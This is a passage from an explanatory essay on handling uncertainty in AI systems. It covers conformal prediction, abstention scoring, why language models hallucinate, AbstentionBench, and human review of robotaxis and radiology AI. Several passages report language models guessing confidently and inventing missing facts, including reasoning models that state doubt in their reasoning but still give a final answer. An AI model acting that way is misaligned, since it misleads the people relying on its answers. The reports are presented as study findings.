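Even without a reliable detector for unfamiliar inputs, engineers can let a system give several possible answers, or none, when it is unsure. A prediction set is a set of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. Abstention means declining to answer or act, usually by handing the case to a person or a fallback system. Mathematicians have proved guarantees for both, some of which hold no matter how inaccurate the underlying model is.

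### Building a prediction set

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains split conformal prediction, the most widely used method. Suppose an engineer has a classifier for animal photographs and 99 labelled photographs that were not in its training data. The engineer wants prediction sets that miss the true label at most 10% of the time.

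1. For each of the 99 photographs, the engineer subtracts the classifier's confidence in the correct label from 1. The result is the photograph's score, and a high score means that the classifier did badly.
2. The engineer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new photograph, the engineer calculates the score that each label would have if it were correct. The prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

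If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every label with at least 20% confidence. A photograph that the classifier rates 55% dog, 30% wolf, 10% fox and 5% cat gets the set "dog or wolf", while one rated 97% dog gets only "dog". In general, with $n$ labelled cases and an error target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$.

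The guarantee follows from ranking the new photograph's true score together with the other 99. If all 100 photographs came from the same process, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It falls at or below the threshold whenever it is among the 90 smallest, which has a 90% chance. Coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer, is therefore 90% on average.

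The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to a bad classifier too. But a bad classifier needs bigger sets to reach 90%, and Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are large random samples of the labels.

The method also needs a lot of data when the error target is strict. With a 10% target and only eight labelled cases, $k$ is 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every label. For the target of one error in a billion that Pappas describes, the engineer would need about a billion labelled cases before the sets could exclude any label.

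### Right on average

The 90% is an average over possible draws of the 99 photographs as well as over new photographs. An engineer who happens to draw easy photographs will set the threshold too low. Actual coverage will usually be between about 83% and 95% with 99 photographs, and between about 88% and 92% with 1,000.

More labelled cases don't fix the other kind of averaging. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, as a range with a 95% chance of being right. The doctor could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet this standard. If 4% of patients are that young, the doctor only has to be right for about 99% of the others.

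Patients would rather have a range with a 95% chance of being right for someone exactly like them. Barber and colleagues credit earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman with proving that, when patients' features vary continuously, no method can promise this for every possible distribution without giving ranges that are infinitely long on average. The data contain no earlier patient with exactly the same age, weight and history, so they can't rule out that the drug works differently for that combination. A method can meet the standard with ranges that tell patients nothing, by giving a random 95% of them the range "any change at all" and the other 5% an empty range. Each patient then has a 95% chance of receiving a correct range.

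Barber and colleagues studied a weaker standard, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A simple way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The ranges then miss 0.5% of all patients, and even if those patients are all in one group that makes up a tenth of the total, the ranges miss only 5% of that group. But 99.5% ranges are usually much wider than 95% ranges, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this approach.

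The standard becomes practical if someone names a limited number of groups beforehand, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35. The engineer can then calculate a separate threshold for each group, given enough labelled cases in each. This helps only with groups that people already worry about, and before 2020 nobody would have named cancer patients who skip laboratory tests for fear of catching a new virus.

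### When the data shift

The proof also assumes exchangeability, which means that past and future cases could be shuffled without changing their joint probability. Coverage can fail without it. For example, if foxes appear only among the future cases and a classifier's only labels are "cat" and "dog", none of its prediction sets can contain "fox", so its coverage on foxes is zero at any threshold.

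*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) concludes that the standard assumptions fail in every example it gives where a model is prone to error and a measure of uncertainty would be most useful. It adds that the failure is often impossible to detect, so a guarantee can create false confidence.

Barber and three co-authors later worked out how much coverage a shift can cost. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), they give each old case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and use a weighted version of the threshold. If the cases are independent, coverage is at least

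$$1 - \alpha - 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i\, d_i, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j}$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced old case $i$ and the one that produces the new case. This is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the two distributions.

Suppose 50 of the 99 labelled cases come from before a change, at a distance of 0.2 from the present, and the other 49 from after it, at a distance of zero. With equal weights, the loss could be up to $2 \times 50 \times 0.2 / 100$, or 20 points, so the bound guarantees only 70% coverage. If the engineer cuts the weight of the older cases to 0.1, the possible loss falls to about 3.6 points and the guarantee rises to about 86%, but the threshold then depends on fewer cases. If every weight were zero, the loss would be zero, but every set would contain every possible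 answer.

Barber and colleagues tested this on records of electricity use in Australia. Ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period, while the weighted version stayed close to it.

An engineer who expects gradual drift can reasonably give older cases less weight without knowing how fast things are changing. But nobody can calculate how much old cases will differ from new ones after a change that hasn't happened yet. If the change is abrupt, even the most recent cases may be very different from new ones, and reweighting old data can then preserve the guarantee only by making the prediction sets too large to be useful. Barber and colleagues say their result is meaningless when the bound on the loss of coverage is very large.

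### Correcting the target after each error

Another repair makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error target after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the error rate the engineer wants, $\alpha_t$ is the target used at step $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't. The constant $\gamma$ controls the size of the adjustment, and Gibbs and Candès use 0.005. If the desired rate is 10%, each miss lowers the target by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises the target by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

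The target can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When it falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next prediction can't miss and the target rises. When it rises above 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction must miss and the target falls. Because the target is confined in this way, the share of misses after $T$ predictions is within $181/T$ of 10% if the target starts at 10%. This holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an opponent.

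The guarantee tightens slowly. After 1,000 predictions, the share of misses could still be 18 percentage points away from 10%, but after 10,000 it must be within two points.

It also allows a long run of failures. Suppose an electricity company is using the method to forecast each day's peak demand when a heatwave arrives. Starting from a target of 10%, the forecast range can miss 23 days in a row before the target drops below zero. For about a week after that, the range would include every possible level of demand. The company may have had very few misses in the mild months before the heatwave, so its long-run miss rate could still be exactly 10%, even with the misses concentrated in the weeks when blackouts were most likely.

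A larger $\gamma$ shortens the run of misses. At $\gamma = 0.05$, at most three misses in a row are possible from the same starting point, but Gibbs and Candès warn that the prediction sets then swing between too large and too small.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the volatility of share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, a version with a fixed target failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, while the adaptive version kept its coverage near 90%. They measured both by average coverage over 500 trading days, or about two years. Missing on 20 days in a row, when two misses in 20 days would be normal, lowers that average by less than four points, so a terrible month would hardly show up in the test.

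The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each prediction was right. The National Academies committee notes that a self-driving car gets this feedback within a few seconds, when it detects where other cars and pedestrians actually went. At the cancer clinic in Pennsylvania, each outcome took 180 days to arrive, so the method could have kept producing for months sets that were too small before it adjusted.

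### When it pays to decline

A simple way to turn prediction sets into abstention is to answer when the set contains one label and hand over the case when it contains more. The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to the answered cases alone. If only 20 of 100 cases get a single label, all ten misses could be among those 20, and half the answers would be wrong.

It is better to start from the cost of a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

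$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p - t$. Answering therefore beats declining only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point on average by answering, and one that is 85% likely to be right loses half a point.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident in Sánchez's test, where it was right about 82% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, it would answer nearly everything and lose about 0.8 points per question, while a program that always declined would lose nothing.

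### Abstaining when the inputs can be anything

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to limit errors that doesn't depend on stated confidence. It works even if an opponent studies the classifier before picking the new inputs.

Suppose a gardener knows that a kind of seed germinates only between two temperatures, but not what they are. In past trials, seeds germinated at 12 to 20 °C and failed at 5 °C and 30 °C. The gardener can safely predict success at 15 °C and failure at 40 °C, but should decline to predict at 8 °C or 25 °C, because either could be inside or outside the range. A gardener who follows this policy will never make a wrong prediction, whatever new temperatures come up.

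Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to more complicated rules. Their algorithm trains a classifier $h$ in the usual way, then searches for another classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. At that point, $h$ can't be wrong about many of the remaining inputs. If it were, the true rule would agree with $h$ on the training examples and disagree with it on those inputs, so the search would not have stopped.

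The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The new inputs are available without labels before the system has to decide where to abstain. This lets the algorithm notice, for example, a suspicious cluster of similar lung scans that would each look normal alone. Without them, an opponent could find one input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it over and over.
- The correct labelling rule hasn't changed. The method can handle unfamiliar scans, but not a change in which scans count as abnormal.
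- The true rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity. If the seeds also germinated at 40 °C, the gardener's confident prediction would be wrong.

The protection takes more data than ordinary learning. If $d$ measures the complexity of the class of rules and $n$ is the number of examples, the error is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, instead of the usual $d/n$ when nothing shifts. With $d/n$ at one in 10,000, the error is about 1% instead of 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate. They also proved that if even the best rule in the class is wrong 1% of the time, no algorithm can guarantee much less than 10% errors and rejections.

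The method limits how often the system abstains on familiar inputs, but it can't limit abstentions on new ones. If the new inputs have nothing in common with the old, the system may abstain on all of them. In a small experiment with handwriting, the training data contained only lower-case letters, while the test data also included capitals. A simplified version of the method was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

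A company that screens images overnight could meet the first assumption, but a robotaxi can't because it has to respond to each scene before the next one appears.

### Why language models guess

Language models can always write "I don't know", but they often guess instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

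The paper traces such guesses partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It argues that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because anyone can use a language model to sort statements into true and false by checking which ones it rates as probable enough. The paper proves that the share of false statements a model produces is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting, minus terms that are usually small. For arbitrary facts that appear nowhere in the training text, such as a stranger's birthday, the sorting has to fail because the true date looks no different from 364 false ones.

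The Good–Turing method estimates how common such facts are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model with no further training should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it is asked for. This assumes the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which the usual training objective encourages.

Later training could teach the model to decline, but most benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten popular ones that the paper examined, nine mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions with four options each. One declines the rest, while the other guesses and gets a quarter of them right:

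| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that declines | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Model that guesses | 77.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 77.5 | −125 |

A developer who wants to top an ordinary leaderboard therefore has a reason to train the model to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers during training also encourage guessing, because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

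### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no change in training can eliminate hallucinations. It defines a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output, and proves that every language model produces some.

The proof is a diagonal argument. We list all the models a training method could produce and all possible questions, then define a "truth" in which the right answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the right answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong on at least one question. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that, if this is correct, developers should aim to manage and disclose hallucinations instead of eliminating them.

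The theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on practical errors. Its proof constructs a "truth" to defeat the models, whereas ordinary facts such as birthdays aren't designed that way. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't explain hallucinations on problems a model can solve.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that a model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. But they prove that enough good training data can make the chance of meeting one of those inputs arbitrarily small. For example, a model that fails on every question longer than a billion words fails on infinitely many questions, but no user would notice. The training data condition is hard to meet when facts change, since a model with excellent data from 2022 would still name the wrong current team for Messi.

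*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a counterexample in which a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers never hallucinates, because it says "I don't know" to everything else. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues' definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a right answer exists. The other definition doesn't, which makes it more useful to someone who wants to avoid being misled. Under that definition hallucination isn't inevitable, but the program that avoids it can't answer most questions.

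General models can also avoid fabrication on a narrow enough subject. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, and several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made nothing up. The test covered only one person's biography, so it can't establish a low fabrication rate on other subjects.

### How well models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some ask about something nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary detail. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. A model that expressed uncertainty or pointed out the missing weight counted as abstaining.

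Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but on MediQ, a set of medical questions, they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 were hardly better than the smallest.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their original versions and found that abstention was 24% worse on average. It worsened even in mathematics, where such training improves accuracy. When the researchers deleted the facts needed to solve a problem, the models often made up replacements. The models sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a final answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline unsolvable ones. A plausible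 cause is that their training rewarded correct final answers but not justified refusals.

An instruction describing when to abstain helped considerably without causing many needless refusals, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubted that it addressed the underlying problem. Another language model graded the responses, and its grades matched people's on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do much better on at least one related test.

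That test is Artificial Analysis's factual test. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise declining to answer. The top score rose from just above zero in November 2025 to 33 and then 44 during 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67. Artificial Analysis updated the test in November 2026, so the latest score may not be exactly comparable with earlier ones.

Much of this progress came from answering more questions correctly rather than declining more often. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so a score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and doesn't fully answer the other 9%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer in only 4.2% of such cases, the lowest rate among models that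 get at least 45% of the questions right.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The test deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. With a threshold of 90% and the same answers, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 24. Fable 5.2 might decline to answer more often if its instructions included the larger penalty.

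Hallucination rates also depend on who measures them and how. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its announcement first gave the model's rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to give its best estimate of performance.

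Some errors occur on easy questions, which give a model little reason to decline. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time they are asked. Although any single answer to such a question will probably be right, a company that asks it a million times can't count on every answer being right.

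### When declining is useless or dangerous

A system can avoid every error by never answering, so a low error rate means little unless we also know what share of cases it answered.

Abstention can also affect some groups more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where the training data leave out some of the people the system will serve. A face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people might abstain on many dark-skinned people. It would make fewer errors about them, but it would deny them whatever service depends on it. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse data, or not using machine learning at all.

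In some settings, abstaining has the same effect as a particular answer. At the Pennsylvania clinic, doctors received no prompt for patients the program rated low-risk. If the program had abstained for patients without recent laboratory tests, their doctors would also have received no prompt, unless the hospital had decided that abstentions should trigger one.

The scoring rule assumes that declining costs nothing. Suppose instead that it costs $s$ points, while a wrong answer costs $L$ and a right one earns 1. Answering is then better whenever

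$$p > \frac{L - s}{1 + L}$$

With $L = 9$, the threshold is 90% if declining has no penalty and 50% if it loses 4 points. If declining loses 9 points, as many as a wrong answer, the system should always give its best guess. When a chatbot declines a history question, its user loses a minute. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a freeway because it can't identify an object ahead may cause a worse crash than a wrong guess would.

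Abstaining can also cause more problems when many systems do it at once. During the San Francisco power cut, each Waymo that stopped made the queue for human help longer.

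## What human review catches and misses

Human review means that a person checks, approves or takes over an AI system's decisions. A company can use it for unfamiliar cases, and the best argument for it is that people know things nobody put into the system. In the summer of 2020, for example, a cancer doctor in Pennsylvania who saw a low risk score beside an empty list of laboratory results could have guessed that the list was empty because of the pandemic, which the program had no information about.

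Gershenson makes a similar case against letting AI systems prescribe medication on their own, which a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in early 2025 would allow. In *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate*, an essay reposted on Naked Capitalism, he argues that medical data overlap, as the Mexican students' records did, because different diseases share symptoms. He concludes that human supervision may always be necessary where health is at stake.

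When two illnesses share the same symptoms, a doctor who sees only the symptoms given to the program can't tell them apart either. Review helps if the doctor can learn something more, for example by examining the patient or ordering a test.

### What a second look is worth

Suppose an AI system errs in 1% of cases and a reviewer catches 90% of its errors. Out of 10,000 cases, the system gets 100 wrong and the reviewer misses 10 of those, which leaves an error rate of 0.1%.

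Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and a human reviewer catches 90% of them, leaving an error rate of 0.1%. That 90% has to be the reviewer's success rate on the cases the system gets wrong, and a company can easily overestimate it. A radiologist who reads 90% of all scans correctly may do much worse on the scans the program misreads, because a blurred scan is hard for both. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, 50 remain and the error rate is 0.5%, five times as high.

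Adding a second reviewer may not help much, because both reviewers may miss the same errors. Suppose a system makes errors in 1% of cases. Half of these errors are obvious slips, which any reviewer catches 95% of the time, and half are hard cases, which any reviewer catches 5% of the time. One reviewer catches half of all errors, which lowers the error rate to 0.5%. Two reviewers catch almost all the slips but still miss about 90% of the hard cases, so the rate falls only to about 0.45%. If each reviewer instead caught 90% of all errors independently of the other, two reviewers would lower the rate to 0.01%, or one error in 10,000 cases.

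### Four conditions for remote help

Robotaxi companies already rely on people for unfamiliar situations. Koopman thinks that, outside very restricted conditions, robotaxis aren't currently viable without remote assistants, who answer a car's questions from an office. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They give advice that a car can use or reject, and they don't steer the cars or watch them continuously.

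Koopman says the safety of this arrangement depends on four conditions:

1. The car has to know when to ask for help.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the car asked.
3. The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
4. The assistant must seldom make a mistake, because the car often can't correct one.

Meeting the second condition can use up the time needed for the third. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene, while traffic keeps moving around the car. The assistant may also have to find out whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether something is under its wheels.

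### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before going and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

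*Response of Waymo LLC* (Davidson, Stoddard and Vu, 2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, gives the company's timeline. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, some of which had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic.

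At the dark signals, the cars largely met the first condition because they asked for confirmation, though they probably asked too often. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and it has since reduced them. Like the detector that raised 50,000 alarms to find 95 novel inputs, the cars took up people's time with cases that mostly didn't need human review.

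The arrangement broke down on the third condition. A hypothetical calculation shows how this can happen to a service that normally has plenty of staff. If each of 3,000 cars needs half a minute of an agent's time every hour, they keep 25 agents busy on average, so with 70 on duty a car rarely waits. But if 829 cars in a blackout each need half a minute every five minutes, those cars alone would keep 83 agents busy. With only 70 on duty, the queue grows until questions arrive more slowly or more agents come on duty.

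Outsiders can't replace the invented numbers with real ones. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies that run driverless vehicles, states that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Even an average rate wouldn't show whether the staff could handle the worst hour.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (Wise, 2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars in the city between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew, although the city had twice messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold.

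Waymo and the city disagree about the extent of the problem. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing in January, a Waymo representative said its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company released the figures three weeks later. It knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars. Wise counts at least four and thinks the true number is higher, because the workers had more urgent things to do than fill in reports. Wise acknowledges that the city's records can't cleanly separate the effects of stalled cars from those of the blackout.

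The second condition may have been a problem too. A post by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Somebody has to decide which car moves first to clear such a jam, and an agent who handles one car's request at a time may not see the jam.

### Repairs and new rules

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests for human review of dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request review less often. This seems sensible given the 7,000 signals the cars crossed, but it reduces human review in the same situation that had overwhelmed the reviewers. It also addresses only blackouts. On July 4, 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco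 seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already adopted stricter rules in April. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that, from July 1, companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and whoever answers must know the car's situation. Remote assistants need training and a driving licence, which can be foreign. Companies must also report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and whether several got stuck at once.

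The reports will leave out most events like those of December 20. A car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve or drive it, and more than 96% of the long stops during the blackout ended without either. A car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes while waiting for an answer, then drives on, wouldn't count.

The Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and approved its expansion in August. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records an objection from San Diego's transit agency, which cited the blackout and feared that stalled cars would block its trolleys. Commission staff replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the DMV. In November, the DMV banned Waymo from freeways after its cars had trouble with construction zones (KTVU,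 *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The first condition matters most in these zones, because nothing prompts a car to request human help when it misidentifies a closed lane as open.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The fourth condition failed on January 12, 2026, a month after Waymo's recall over school buses. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin met a school bus picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

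Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them apparently before the Waymo did. Unlike those drivers, the Waymo had acted correctly until it requested human review, which led it to make the same error.

Markey's office reports that every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but says the Austin case casts doubt on this. The claim is hard to believe for questions like the one in Austin. The car asked because it wasn't sure whether the bus's signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Koopman makes the same point about a car that asks what colour a traffic light is. Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence was to blame. But the car was standing still, so a split-second delay would hardly have mattered, and an agent in Michigan probably wasn't one of Waymo's overseas staff, who hold foreign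 licences.

### Radiologists and wrong advice

The agent in Austin made the mistake without any recommendation from the car. In hospitals, the program usually makes a recommendation and a doctor decides whether to accept it. This creates a different danger called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong AI suggestions affect radiologists' readings of mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes the design. 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Before grading each one, they saw a grade that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen these grades themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were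 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. If reviewers caught errors at these rates in the earlier example, where the system errs in 1% of cases, between 0.5% and 0.8% of cases would still be wrong after review.

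Those rates may not carry over to a hospital. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust, whereas these radiologists had just seen the AI get ten out of ten right. Some of the errors may also have been harmless. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), which describes a similar experiment with trainees, treats grades 1 and 2 as equivalent because both mean the finding is benign.

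*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) later found the same bias in readings of brain scans, but with a different pattern. Nine readers looked for bulges in blood vessels on 20 scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the number of readings rated unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 without the AI to 7 of 30 with it among inexperienced readers. It fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. Experience seems to have protected the last group completely, but with only three readers in each group, one who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could make a large difference.

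Warning reviewers about AI errors doesn't reliably help. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The same review describes an AI assistant that improved pathologists' results overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. This is worse than the shared difficulty in the earlier calculation, where the reviewer only failed to notice the error, because the program's answer made pathologists less likely to get a hard case right.

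Some hospitals might ask doctors to record their own reading before seeing the AI's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) covers radiology trainees who reassessed mammograms this way. They changed grades about as often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A doctor can therefore become surer of a diagnosis without looking at the image again.

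### Reviewers who are worse than the machine

A reviewer can also overrule a system that was right. Let $e$ be the system's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The final error rate is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Review reduces errors only if $ec$, the share of answers the reviewer corrects, is greater than $(1-e)f$, the share the reviewer makes wrong. With an error rate of 1% and a reviewer who corrects half the errors, the reviewer has to overrule fewer than about 0.5% of right answers ($f$). If the reviewer overrules one right answer in 100, the final error rate is about 1.5%, and the hospital would have fewer errors without review.

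As systems improve, this standard gets harder to meet, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could wrongly change. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study gave the wrong grade for about 18% of mammograms even when the program's suggestion was right. If they rejected correct suggestions at the same rate from a program that was right 99% of the time, their final grades would be right only about 82% of the time. They would presumably learn to defer to such a program, but if they always deferred, they would catch none of its errors.

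*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest study of whether people and AI do better together than alone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be chance. This contradicts Gershenson's claim that combinations of people and machines tend to do better than either alone. Combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing.

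People who are better than the program at a task can usually tell which of its answers to change, while people who are worse often change the wrong ones. In a 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies note that recent studies cast doubt on whether a human reader and an AI tool correct each other's errors. They warn that people may accept advice because it comes from a machine, which is called automation bias, or reject it for the same reason.

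The experiments are weaker evidence about how reviewers handle novel cases. They mostly measure average accuracy on tasks designed in advance, whereas the argument for review concerns rare cases that no one designed for. A reviewer could lower a program's average accuracy and still be the only one to notice that a pandemic had emptied the laboratory. It would then make sense to call on people only for some cases, but the system would have to recognise those cases, which is again Koopman's first condition.

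### Losing practice

Review also depends on skills that people may lose when a machine does most of the work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In the study, 19 doctors carried out 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some before their clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen and some after. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of about a fifth.

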